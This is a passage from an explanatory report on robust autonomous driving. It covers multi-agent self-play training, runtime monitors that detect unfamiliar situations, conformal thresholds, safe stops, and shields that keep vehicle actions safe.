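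Cornelisse and colleagues also selected the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often, such as merges and busy junctions. The at-fault rate in these scenes was 4.9% with no data, 2.6% with 30 minutes, 2.8% with 3 hours and 2.1% with 30 hours. Some replayed drivers cut in so abruptly that hardly any response could have avoided them. But the training scenes were also short and mostly uneventful, so the policies had little practice at difficult coordination.

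When rule-based (IDM) drivers replaced the recorded ones in the same 200 scenes, human data helped less consistently. The at-fault rate was 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with 30 minutes of it and 3.6% with 3 hours. Each figure is uncertain by about half a percentage point, so the 3-hour policy was not measurably better than pure self-play. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to the kind of drivers in the recordings.

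Training on more varied scenes helped far more than adding human data. Without any human data, the at-fault rate among replayed drivers in the hard scenes was 46% after self-play on 10 training scenes, 7.6% after 1,000 and 4.9% after 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the 50,000 scenes lowered the rate to 2.6%. Extra scenes are also easier to obtain than demonstrations, because self-play needs only the road layout, starting positions and destinations, not a record of how anyone drove.

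### Practising on the map of a new city

Wang and colleagues moved a driving policy from Boston to Singapore, where it had a success rate of 42% before they adapted it. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a lane-level map of the new city, speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density, and uses no recorded driving from that city. A simple program places cars on the lanes of each map segment and gives them destinations. Wang and colleagues generated 25,600 of these scenarios, eight for each of 3,200 segments. The Boston policy then drove every car in them and learned by self-play for a billion steps, which took 72 hours on one graphics processor.

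The imitation policy from Boston also served as the anchor for a KL penalty like the one above, with λ at 0.08, so the cars could keep what they had learned from people in Boston and change mainly what Singapore's roads required. Cars trained by self-play without the pretrained policy and the penalty reached their destinations in about 99% of trials, but their movements matched recorded human driving much less closely.

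With NOMAD, the success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version of the policy Wang and colleagues tested. Replayed human trips, rounded to the simulator's permitted movements, reached the destination in 88% of trials, so the best versions had little room to improve on this measure. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. The share of trials in which the car failed after leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share of failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7% of trials.

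The policy needed Singapore's map. When Wang and colleagues gave the Boston policy extra self-play in Boston instead, its success in Singapore levelled off well below NOMAD's. Recorded Singapore driving added much less than the map did. A policy trained with both self-play and recordings from 3,200 Singapore scenes did only modestly better than NOMAD.

In the cross-play test, which paired policies from five runs, one saved version succeeded in 92.7% of trials both with copies of itself and with policies from other runs. Its success rate fell when the other cars replayed human trajectories, but stayed well above the unadapted policy's. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to lost conventions, since a merge that depends on the other car making room will fail if that car keeps to its recorded path. Policies from different runs can therefore work well together and still be poorly matched to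 other traffic.

NOMAD suits a planned expansion, where the developer knows the next city and has months to prepare. It can't help with a change that is missing from the map, such as lanes that a road crew closed overnight. The map may also leave out some permanent features. Wang and colleagues found that kerbside parking and unmapped access areas were underrepresented in training, and they note that a map records little about local driving customs.

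### Randomised worlds

If a developer does not know which change is coming, it can vary as much as possible. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, describe a simulator built for this purpose at the driving-software company Applied Intuition. It takes the roads from real maps and a few synthetic towns, but generates the traffic itself. Gigaflow had already randomised its drivers' sizes and priorities. TerraZero also adds scripted events and road users:

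- construction zones, with cones that close a lane and sometimes a stationary worker
- clusters of crashed cars, in several arrangements
- parked cars, buses and lorries, and debris in the lane
- pedestrians who use crossings and pedestrians who walk out elsewhere
- rule-based drivers who may switch between cautious and assertive styles during an episode

Each traffic light changes independently, at random intervals. The cars' steering and acceleration settings also vary, and the policy receives them as input so that it can adjust. In each episode, about 30% of the cars do not receive their destination and have to follow the road sensibly without it. The scripted road users also prevent the policy from relying on everyone around it being a copy of itself.

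One policy trained this way scored 94.19 on the ordinary nuPlan benchmark, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. Wu and colleagues also tested it on InterPlan, which edits recorded nuPlan scenes to include rarer situations, such as construction zones, accident sites, jaywalking pedestrians, and overtaking with oncoming traffic. The policy scored 70.87 out of 100 on the official set of 80 scenes, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier system, a hand-written planner that compares 60 possible paths at every step. On a larger set of 335 scenes, TerraZero's policy lost most of its points for making too little progress and few for collisions.

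These situations are rare in recorded traffic, but TerraZero's policy had practised situations similar to nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues point this out and credit the generated scenes for the high score. The result is good evidence that a policy can learn to handle a rare event that engineers have anticipated and simulated, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle events that nobody has simulated.

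One test used Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. A policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism there, almost the same as the 0.748 scored by a policy whose training included Singapore. Safety scores in Singapore were also high. The policy trained on American maps had apparently learned to follow the direction of its lane, which its inputs describe, rather than to keep to one side of the road.

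This result seems to conflict with NOMAD, where training in Boston transferred poorly to Singapore. Their scores can't be compared directly, because TerraZero mainly measured realism and safety, averaging about 100 scenes for each figure, while NOMAD counted how often cars reached their destinations. Still, a likely explanation is that TerraZero's training was much more varied. In TerraZero, even a policy trained on five synthetic towns came close to policies trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes. A developer with a sufficiently varied simulator may therefore not need to train on each new city's map, although the car still needs that map while driving.

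TerraZero gives the policy the exact positions of all the objects it observes, so a good score does not account for what a camera would miss. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that varying the steering and acceleration does not fully reproduce real vehicle physics, such as tyre friction.

### Pedestrians and cyclists who learn too

A scripted pedestrian follows a fixed routine, so a car can learn that routine instead of how pedestrians behave. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together in the TerraZero simulator. The three groups share the part of the network that interprets the scene, but each has its own way of moving and its own rewards. Pedestrians, for example, lose a little reward for being in the road, which leads them to wait at the kerb and occasionally to cross where they shouldn't. A car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian.

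Chang and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on the same maps with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists.

| Training | InterPlan, 80 scenes | InterPlan, 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, pedestrians and cyclists all learn | 67.50 | 70.14 |
| Only cars learn | 54.19 | 66.65 |
| TerraZero (only cars learn) | 70.87 | 71.31 |

In this comparison, letting pedestrians and cyclists learn raised the score by 13 points on the smaller set and 3.5 on the larger one. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller set's greater concentration of difficult interactions, though results from only 80 scenes are also more subject to chance. TerraZero's policy scored higher still on both sets even though its pedestrians were scripted, so other differences between the two training methods evidently mattered at least as much as whether the pedestrians could learn.

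The learned road users made the simulated traffic more realistic. When Chang and colleagues gave all three groups the same rewards and way of moving, overall realism fell from 0.721 to 0.686, and the cars' behaviour deteriorated most. But they warn that right-of-way customs and traffic laws may not emerge if neither the rewards nor the simulated physics represent them. They also haven't tested the policy on real roads.

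### Rebuilding the scenes where a driver took over

When something goes wrong, developers also learn which events they missed. During road tests, a safety driver takes control if the car seems about to make a mistake, which engineers call a disengagement. Each one provides only a few seconds of data, and many are uninformative about the policy because the driver may have intervened for an unrelated reason. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to identify the useful cases and use them for training.

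The method works backwards from the moment the driver took over. A prediction network, trained on the policy's own simulated history, generates 1,000 predictions of where each nearby road user will be one second later. If the road user's actual position has a probability below 0.01% under those predictions, the method treats the behaviour as outside the policy's simulated history. It takes the first such moment as the reason for the disengagement, and discards the case if it finds none.

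It then rebuilds the scene in a simulator. In some episodes the road user repeats the unusual behaviour, and in others a driving model controls the road user, who then usually behaves normally. The policy therefore learns to respond to the danger without treating every cyclist as a threat.

Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They reconstructed 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking car cut in sharply. They used fewer than 5% of each group for training. They compared the method with a policy trained on direct replays of the recorded cases and one that used a randomly chosen moment as the reason.

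| Training | Rushing pedestrian or cyclist: collided / passed | Sudden cut-in: collided / passed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replay | 45% / 55% | 42% / 58% |
| Random moment | 12% / 49% | 35% / 50% |
| Identified reason | 0% / 82% | 6% / 81% |

The car got stuck in the cases that were neither collisions nor passes. The policy trained from a random moment had become too cautious to drive well and got stuck in 39% of the pedestrian and cyclist cases. The policy trained from the identified reason still got stuck in 18%. Starting the simulation when the driver took over produced almost no improvement, because the mistake had usually already happened by then.

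Only one car learned in these experiments, so they do not test multi-agent training, although the same reconstructed scenes could be added to self-play. The method looks for unusual movement by other road users, so it would probably discard two kinds of failure that Waymo's cars have had on real roads. In one, a car drives between cones into a closed lane, while the other road users may all move normally. In the other, an officer signals while standing in one place.

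Even when this works, the policy improves only after the event has happened at least once. That is acceptable when a safety driver is there to prevent harm, but a driverless car has nobody on board to do so.

### Whether the other cars need to learn

*DriveZero*, from the carmaker Xiaomi, gives a reason to doubt that a policy benefits from training alongside other learning cars, as most of these methods assume. Its standard policy was the only learning car in its training. Half of its simulated worlds contained replayed traffic and half contained IDM drivers, some of which braked hard without warning. This policy scored 94.25 on the nuPlan test where TerraZero's scored 94.19, a negligible difference. Letting the policy also control some of the surrounding cars improved its nuPlan results only slightly.

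Xiaomi's researchers blame the benchmark, because the background cars in nuPlan's reactive test follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), so a policy gains little there from having practised with drivers who negotiate. They still use self-play for the version meant for real roads, because they expect it to produce more natural interactions. That expectation is plausible, but they can't confirm it on this benchmark and would need a test with traffic that reacts as people do.

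Cornelisse and colleagues found some support for it in a related comparison. Policies trained alone among replayed human drivers were at fault in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with such drivers, less often than the spiced policies. But when one of these policies drove every car, it was at fault in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes, more often than policies trained by self-play. Each policy did best in the kind of traffic it had trained in, so testing it only in that kind will tend to overstate how well it drives in other traffic.

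A sensible compromise is to mix different kinds of simulated drivers. DriveZero's simulator can put replayed, rule-based and learning cars in one scene, and TerraZero combines learning cars with scripted ones. This takes more engineering effort than pure self-play, but it avoids relying on a single model of how other people drive.

### The limit of wider training

Each of these methods enlarges the set of events that training covers, but something still has to determine how far. In NOMAD, the map determines which roads appear. In spiced self-play, the choice of recorded drivers determines which habits count as human. Zhou and colleagues use real failures to determine what to add, but only after the failures occur and only if a road user moved strangely.

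TerraZero's engineers wrote eight generators of scripted road users, and a scene can use any combination of them. That gives 256 combinations before positions, sizes and timings vary. None includes an officer directing traffic, and Wu and colleagues list emergency vehicles as a future addition. Running the simulator for longer would produce more arrangements of what the eight generators already create.

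Developers can automate the choice of training situations, for example by rewarding some of the simulated cars for confusing the others. These cars may find manoeuvres that no engineer would have listed, but they can only use the movements, objects and roads that the simulator contains.

A policy can still cope with an event outside that set. The American-trained policy managed left-hand traffic, which it had never seen, and wide training makes such success more likely. The policy succeeded because its inputs already included the lane's direction and its reward already favoured following it. Its inputs don't include an officer's raised arm, and its reward doesn't favour obeying one. Engineers could add everything needed to train for that signal only if they had foreseen it.

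## Detecting an unfamiliar situation while driving

A car trained without traffic officers could still respond sensibly to one if an onboard component detected that the situation was unfamiliar. Engineers call this component a runtime monitor. It checks the driving system during use and raises an alarm when the system may be about to fail, which a driving policy does not do by itself.

### From signal to alarm

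Many times a second, the monitor computes a signal, a number that should rise when the situation is unfamiliar or a failure is likely. It compares the signal with a threshold that engineers set beforehand from recorded driving. If the signal stays above the threshold for long enough, the monitor raises an alarm, and the car has whatever time is left to slow down, stop or get help.

The time left to react depends on the car's speed. A car doing 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second and needs about 19 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor takes one second to raise the alarm, its signal must start rising at least 33 metres before the danger. At 105 km/h, that distance is about 114 metres.

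Researchers usually grade a signal by its AUROC, the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen failure or unfamiliar case than for a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to agree on scenes like those in training, because the networks learned from similar data. In an unfamiliar scene, their outputs may differ because training did not push them to agree there. Their disagreement is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant experience and could be reduced with more data.

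Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tried this on simulated cars that had learned by imitating an expert driver. Each network k in their ensemble estimated qₖ(y | o), the likelihood that the expert would choose path y when the observation was o. Their signal was the variance of the logarithms across the ensemble:

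u(y) = Varₖ[ log qₖ(y | o) ].

If three networks give a path log-likelihoods of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, the signal is about 0.007. If they give −1, −6 and −11, it is about 17.

The cars then drove on hills, roundabouts and oddly angled turns, none of which had appeared in training. For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and looked at the method's signal four seconds before the crash. Disagreement within the ensemble gave a useful warning, but a single network's likelihood did not.

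They also used the ensemble to choose safer paths by picking the path whose lowest rating was highest. This raised the success rate on roundabouts from 20% for a single network to 42%, and on hills from 70% to 88%. The car still failed on most roundabouts, so in another version it requested an expert demonstration whenever disagreement between the networks passed the threshold. Its success rate rose as it learned from more demonstrations.

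Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar signal from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, normally only during training. With Monte Carlo dropout, engineers leave it on and run the same observation through the network K times. Each pass k gives slightly different action probabilities πₖ and a slightly different estimate Vₖ of the future reward. The spread of the estimates around their mean V̄ gives one measure of uncertainty, and the disagreement over actions gives another:

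U_value = √( (1/K) Σ (Vₖ − V̄)² )

U_action = H( (1/K) Σ πₖ ) − (1/K) Σ H(πₖ)

H is the entropy, −Σ p · log p, which is highest when all the actions are equally probable. If one pass gives "go" a probability of 0.9 and "yield" 0.1, and a second pass gives the reverse, U_action is about 0.37. If both passes give each action 0.5, U_action is zero, because the two passes produce the same probabilities.

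### Cars that seek out their neighbours' uncertainty

Researchers at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg used this signal to decide what a policy should practise. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, from October 2026, one network drives all 32 cars in a simulated scene. At the start of each episode, the program randomly assigns half of the cars a probing role and the other half a neutral one. Neutral cars earn the ordinary driving reward. Probing cars also earn

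(1/3) · Σ ( Uⱼ(t) − Uⱼ(t−1) ),

summed over the three nearest cars j, where U is U_value plus U_action from five dropout passes. The reward depends on the rise in uncertainty, so a probing car gains nothing by simply staying close to a car that is already uncertain. Once the neutral cars have learned to handle a manoeuvre, it no longer raises their uncertainty, and the probing cars have to find another.

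All the cars practise ordinary driving for the first 750 million steps. The probing reward then phases in over 250 million steps and stays at full strength for another 500 million. The network receives each car's role as an input, and without that input the policy did slightly worse than ordinary self-play. In the main tests, every car the policy controls has the neutral role.

The researchers sorted about 113,000 simulated cars by uncertainty, using 10,000 Waymo scenes kept out of training. In the least uncertain tenth, 1.01% of cars collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. Uncertainty is therefore a good indicator of difficult scenes. But these scenes came from the same collection as the training scenes, so the result doesn't show that uncertainty also rises in unfamiliar ones. An alarm for the most uncertain tenth would also be false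 about 85% of the time.

The policy also transferred better to nuPlan and to Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded traffic, without further training.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary self-play | With probing cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | score | 99.29% | 99.41% |
| | collisions | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan | score | 97.97% | 99.12% |
| | collisions | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | score | 78.03% | 82.39% |
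| | collisions | 9.66% | 9.84% |

The two transfer tests used log replay, which raised the collision rates for every method. However, the score and collision rate reported for nuPlan can't both follow the paper's definitions. The paper defines the score as the share of trials in which the car reaches its destination without a collision, so a score of 99.12% allows collisions in at most 0.88% of trials, but the reported collision rate is 9.53%.

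The rate of reaching the destination did rise, from 98.3% to 99.2% on nuPlan and from 89.3% to 93.1% on Argoverse 2, so the probing cars probably helped the policy complete trips more than avoid collisions. The 17% lower failure rate that the paper's introduction gives for Waymo matches only the drop in unfinished trips, from 0.24% to 0.20%, while collisions and departures from the road both increased.

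The method needs uncertainty estimates only for the training rewards. The finished policy makes a single pass through the network and computes no uncertainty, so it cannot warn that a situation is unfamiliar while driving. The researchers suggest that uncertainty estimates could also flag difficult scenes during driving, but this would require extra passes through the network. All the tests were in simulation, and the reward left out traffic rules such as right of way.

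### Distance from training and errors of prediction

A monitor can also ignore the policy and measure how far an observation x lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this with the formula

D(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average training observation and S, the covariance matrix, describes how the inputs vary together. With one input, D is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If training speeds average 10 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2, a speed of 16 scores 9. With several inputs, the formula also picks up odd combinations, such as a common speed and a common following distance that rarely occur together.

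Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that this distance works best when the training data form a roughly elliptical cloud. Driving data may not, since they include both empty freeways and crowded junctions. A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean danger. A carnival float may look unlike anything in the training data, but the car can often follow it slowly.

Prediction error measures surprise more directly. The monitor predicts where nearby road users will be, waits, and compares the prediction with what happened. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, add up the evidence over time with a method called CUSUM:

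Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + log( g(eₜ) / f(eₜ) ) ).

Here eₜ is the latest error, f(eₜ) is how probable such an error is in familiar driving, and g(eₜ) is how probable it is in unfamiliar driving. An error twice as probable in unfamiliar driving as in familiar driving adds about 0.69 to the running total. If the threshold is 4.6, seven such errors in a row raise the alarm. One such error isn't enough, which prevents a false alarm over a single strange movement but delays detection when the situation really is unfamiliar.

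Guo and Su also found that prediction errors fall into a low group and a high group. Errors are mostly low on highways but often switch between the two groups at busy urban junctions. A single threshold therefore tends to be too sensitive in one setting or too slow in the other. Their monitor estimates which group the current error belongs to and adjusts the threshold.

The average detection delay was 8.2 steps when the monitor had the true distribution g, and 12.4 steps when it did not. The second figure is more relevant to unforeseen events, because nobody can know g for them in advance. A delay of 12.4 steps would last 1.2 seconds at ten steps a second, but 6.2 seconds at two. Each check took 5.1 milliseconds, compared with 29.4 for Monte Carlo dropout and 38.7 for an ensemble. Guo and Su created the unfamiliar cases by altering recorded trajectories within the limits of vehicle physics,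 so delays could differ in unfamiliar traffic that occurs naturally.

A prediction-error monitor would probably miss an officer who stands still and signals. It might react to drivers who follow the officer's signal through a red light, but only after they start moving.

No single detector is best for every kind of change. Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing with a single agent. Several were good at detecting corrupted observations, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were much harder to detect. Results also varied in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a detector that estimates how common an observation was in training had an AUROC of 0.53 for a change that broke the usual correlations and 0.78 for one that rescaled the dynamics. An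 unforeseen event could be of either kind, so a developer can't choose the best detector in advance.

### Learning from the moments when a driver took over

A monitor can learn what tends to happen before a failure instead of measuring unfamiliarity. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, built one at the Technical University of Munich with recordings from BMW test cars. They counted a recording as a failure if the safety driver took over or the car's safety system returned control to the driver. One network learned to recognise these failures from camera images, and another from the car's motion. The system averaged their failure probabilities.

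In 14 hours of driving, the early warning system predicted failures seven seconds in advance with more than 85% accuracy and a false positive rate of 20%. The IO+ news article *New early warning system for self-driving cars warns of overly complex situations* gives the accuracy and warning time but omits the false positive rate. Seven seconds is plenty of time for most manoeuvres, but the warnings are hard to act on if the system also flags a fifth of ordinary driving.

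*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) describes the data and a later version of the failure predictor. The recordings came from six months of test drives around Munich and contained 2,549 takeovers. Kuhn used the ten seconds before each takeover and an equal number of ten-second clips from uneventful driving. The later version also used the car's planned paths, because a car that is still driving straight may already be switching between plans for avoiding an obstacle. It predicted over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate below 15%. At a rate of 15%, false warnings would take up about three minutes of an uneventful 20-minute drive.

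Kuhn compared the image-based part of the system with a measure of disagreement among an ensemble of five networks that predicted the steering angle. The image monitor had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.635 for the ensemble, which did no better than chance at predicting failures seven seconds ahead. This suggests that examples of a system's own failures are very useful for predicting more failures of the same kind. The result isn't decisive against ensembles, because the five networks were stand-ins and did not drive the BMW cars.

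A more recent study, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026), supports this. It tested monitors for a network that maps lanes from camera images. Among the monitors that used the network's internal activity, one that measured only novelty reached an AUROC of at most 0.729, while one that learned from the network's past errors reached 0.780. A monitor that also learned from the errors but used only the network's output reached 0.825.

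The same pattern appeared with a network that plans a car's path. Here a failure meant that the planned path differed from the human driver's by more than two metres on average. A monitor using the planner's internal activity scored 0.868, while one using only the car's motion, its route command and the planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal activity to the second monitor did not measurably improve it. A company that buys a driving system could therefore build a useful monitor without seeing inside the network, though it would still need examples of failures.

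According to TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, the Munich system can only recognise situations that test cars have met before. Pooling recordings across a fleet lets every car learn from one car's failure, but the first car to meet a new kind of situation may get no warning.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold with a known error rate. Engineers take K signals from ordinary driving, choose an acceptable error rate δ and sort the signals from smallest to largest. The threshold C is the signal in position

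(K + 1)(1 − δ),

rounded up if necessary. With 999 signals and δ at 1%, C is the 990th. The next signal from ordinary driving then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding C, whatever the shape of the data.

The guarantee assumes that the old signals and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. In practice, the new drive has to come from the same conditions as the old ones. An unfamiliar situation breaks this assumption, so the guarantee limits false alarms in familiar driving but does not establish how many unfamiliar situations the monitor will catch.

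The broken assumption is more dangerous when a planner uses C as a safety margin. Suppose 99% of past predictions of pedestrians' positions were within 1.5 metres of their actual positions, so the car keeps that much extra distance. If pedestrians start behaving differently, the margin may be too small, and the car has no new margin to replace it. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that such guarantees "collapse" when conditions change. They widen the margin by an amount that depends on r, a limit on how much conditions have changed. In a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, the wider margins met a 90% target in all ten altered environments.

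To use this method, however, engineers have to know or estimate r. Rahaman and colleagues estimate it from data gathered in the same or similar conditions, using something the car can observe, such as traffic density. They acknowledge that r cannot be known without prior knowledge. The method therefore suits denser traffic or poorer visibility, but not an event for which there is no similar data.

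Other road users can also break the assumption by reacting to the car. A car with a wider safety margin may leave a larger gap, and more drivers may then cut in than in the original data. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) proposes recalibrating repeatedly as other road users react, and gives conditions under which the process settles. It may not settle, because new calibration data change the car's policy, which changes how others behave and makes the data out of date again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this circular dependency.

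The same problem arises when several agents use conformal thresholds. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that changing the safety margins may invalidate a guarantee, because it also changes the agents' policies. By the same reasoning, a developer who updates a fleet's software should recalibrate its monitors, even if the roads have not changed.

### One true alarm in a hundred

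Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor detects 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the familiar ones. In a million situations, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

| Situation | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
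| Familiar | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are true, or about one in a hundred. Perfect detection would add five true alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in 10,000 would make about half of the alarms true, so developers have far more to gain from reducing false alarms than from improving detection.

Guo and Su's results show the same effect in an actual monitor. Its AUROC was high, at 0.93 with one prediction network and 0.95 with another, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.11 and 0.20. This area is roughly the share of alarms that are true, averaged over different thresholds. The older version of CUSUM did worse, at 0.05 and 0.08.

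Waiting for several high signals in a row removes brief false alarms, and Kuhn's system averages its predictions over three seconds for this reason. But this doesn't help much when the cause persists, such as an unusual but harmless bridge that may keep the signal high for as long as the car is on it. Developers can tolerate such alarms much more easily if the car responds by slowing down a little than if it stops in traffic or calls a remote worker.

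Published test results can hide how often a monitor raises false alarms. Half of the clips in Kuhn's data ended in a takeover, which is useful for training but far more often than in ordinary driving. A developer who reports a monitor's accuracy should therefore also report how many false alarms it raises per hour on ordinary roads.

### Confident errors

A policy can also be wrong when its uncertainty signal is too low to trigger a warning. In the Mercedes-Benz and Freiburg study, about 1% of the cars with the lowest uncertainty still failed. These errors have several possible causes, and lowering the warning threshold can't fix all of them.

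A car's observation may lack the information that makes a situation unusual. If the inputs include an officer's position but not the raised arm, the officer looks like any other person standing near the road. Every network in an ensemble receives the same observation, which is close to the training data. No monitor that relies on those inputs alone could distinguish the officer from an ordinary pedestrian.

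The networks may also have all learned the same mistake. The Tartu policy drove around stop lines through the oncoming lane because its reward made that worthwhile. An ensemble trained with the same reward would probably agree on the manoeuvre. More training could make the networks agree more closely, making the monitor even less likely to raise an alarm.

Conventions can also cause confident errors. On the narrow road, a northbound car from one training run goes first because its southbound partners always yielded. It has met this situation thousands of times, so dropout would probably show little uncertainty even when the other driver won't yield. An ensemble of networks from runs with different conventions might do better, but the networks would disagree at every such gap, including the many where the other driver was about to yield.

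Kuhn argues that a monitor trained on recorded failures is less prone to overconfidence, because each recording documents a failure, however confident the system was. This helps with errors that safety drivers have already caught. For other errors, developers have to look for failures that raised no alarm. They could run the monitor through the five staged versions of the junction with the officer and count how often the car drives on against the officer's signal without the monitor raising an alarm.

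## Stopping safely or handing control to the person in the car

An alarm is useful only if the car can do something better than keep following the policy that caused it. The car can brake, pull over, switch to simpler software or ask someone on board to drive. Each takes time and depends on some part of the system still working.

### What counts as a safe stop

The minimal risk condition is the state a car tries to reach when it can't continue its trip. The name is misleading because the remaining risk need not be the lowest available. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE International's definition requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

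The UN's new rules for automated driving also leave open where the car stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the car may stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking spot. Despite the vote in June, the rules themselves are still a draft. They take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object within six months of 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

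Stopping in the lane needs little more than working brakes, but it leaves the car in traffic. A parking spot is much safer, but to reach one the car has to steer past other vehicles and notice anyone nearby, possibly using the same software that has just set off the alarm and is now harder to trust.

### A simpler controller in reserve

Engineers can reduce this dependence by adding a second controller that performs only a few simple tasks, such as keeping the car in its lane and braking. They can prove properties of this controller that they can't prove of a large neural network. The learned policy drives only while the simple controller could still bring the car to safety.

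Suppose the backup needs τ seconds to react and then brakes at b metres per second squared. From speed v, it can stop before a stationary obstacle at distance d if

d ≥ v·τ + v²/(2b).

At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 26 metres to stop. Many times a second, a switching program predicts where the policy's proposed action would put the car. If the car would still have room to stop from there, the program allows the action. If not, the backup controller brakes immediately, while there is still room.

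The car starts in a state from which it can stop, and every permitted action leads to another such state, so it can always stop. This argument doesn't depend on how good the policy is, so it also applies when the policy faces a situation unlike anything in its training.

It does depend on the road and the other road users. If the obstacle is a car travelling at 36 km/h that brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it will travel at least 6 metres before stopping, so a gap of 20 metres is enough. But if that car hits a wall, it stops sooner, and 20 metres is too short. Ice lowers b, and the inequality leaves out any obstacle that the sensors miss. A backup that prevents only collisions would also let the car drive past an officer's raised arm on an empty road.

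### Shields for one car and for several

A shield applies the same idea to individual actions. It removes unsafe actions from the policy's options, or replaces one after the policy chooses it. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires a shield to be correct and to interfere only when an action would break the safety rule.

To build a shield, engineers write the safety rule in a formal language and make a simplified model of the world with a finite number of states. An algorithm marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks any state in which the environment could leave the car with no action that avoids a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that keep the car out of the marked states.

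*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) compared a central shield, which checks all the agents' actions together, with a set of shields that each cover part of the environment. Both approaches kept the agents safe during training without making the learned policies worse, and the set of shields worked better with more agents. Neither is easy to use on public roads, where no shield can correct the actions of human drivers.

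The narrow road from earlier shows what happens when each car has only its own shield. Any pair of actions is safe unless both cars go. If the northbound car's shield must work whatever the southbound car does, it permits only the actions

{ aᴺ : (aᴺ, aˢ) is safe for every aˢ }.

"Go" is not in this set, because the southbound car might go too. The southbound car's shield excludes "go" for the same reason, so both cars wait forever.

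*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves a two-agent problem with this structure by giving the agents obligations. If the southbound car must always yield, the northbound car's shield can ignore the possibility that the southbound car goes.

| Shielding | Northbound car may | Southbound car may | Outcome |
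|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shields, no obligations | yield | yield | both wait |
| Southbound car must yield | go or yield | yield | northbound car can go |
| Northbound car must yield | yield | go or yield | southbound car can go |

With more cars, each car's safety may depend on the others meeting their obligations, which they do only if it meets its own. To avoid a circular proof, Adalat and colleagues check all the obligations together. Their algorithm accepts a set of obligations only if together they imply the safety rule and every agent always has a permitted action that complies with them. During training, a second program chooses among the accepted sets based on the reward they earn, so the agents can look for a better set without ever using an unsafe one.

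The shields guarantee that no sequence of events the shielded agents can produce will break the rule. But this holds only if every agent carries a shield from the same accepted set and the model represents the world accurately enough. The guarantee therefore depends on a shared convention, which a human driver coming south has not agreed to follow. If the designers allow for anything that driver might do, the northbound car has to wait until the road is clear. If they assume the driver will yield, the guarantee fails when the driver doesn't.

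*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reviews several other designs that need different assumptions, including one in which only some of the agents have to switch to a backup policy. In another, agents resolve safety violations in an agreed order of priority, which requires immediate communication and fully predictable movements. Those requirements are hard to meet on public roads, where most cars don't exchange messages and tyres sometimes slip.

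### When a stationary car is the danger

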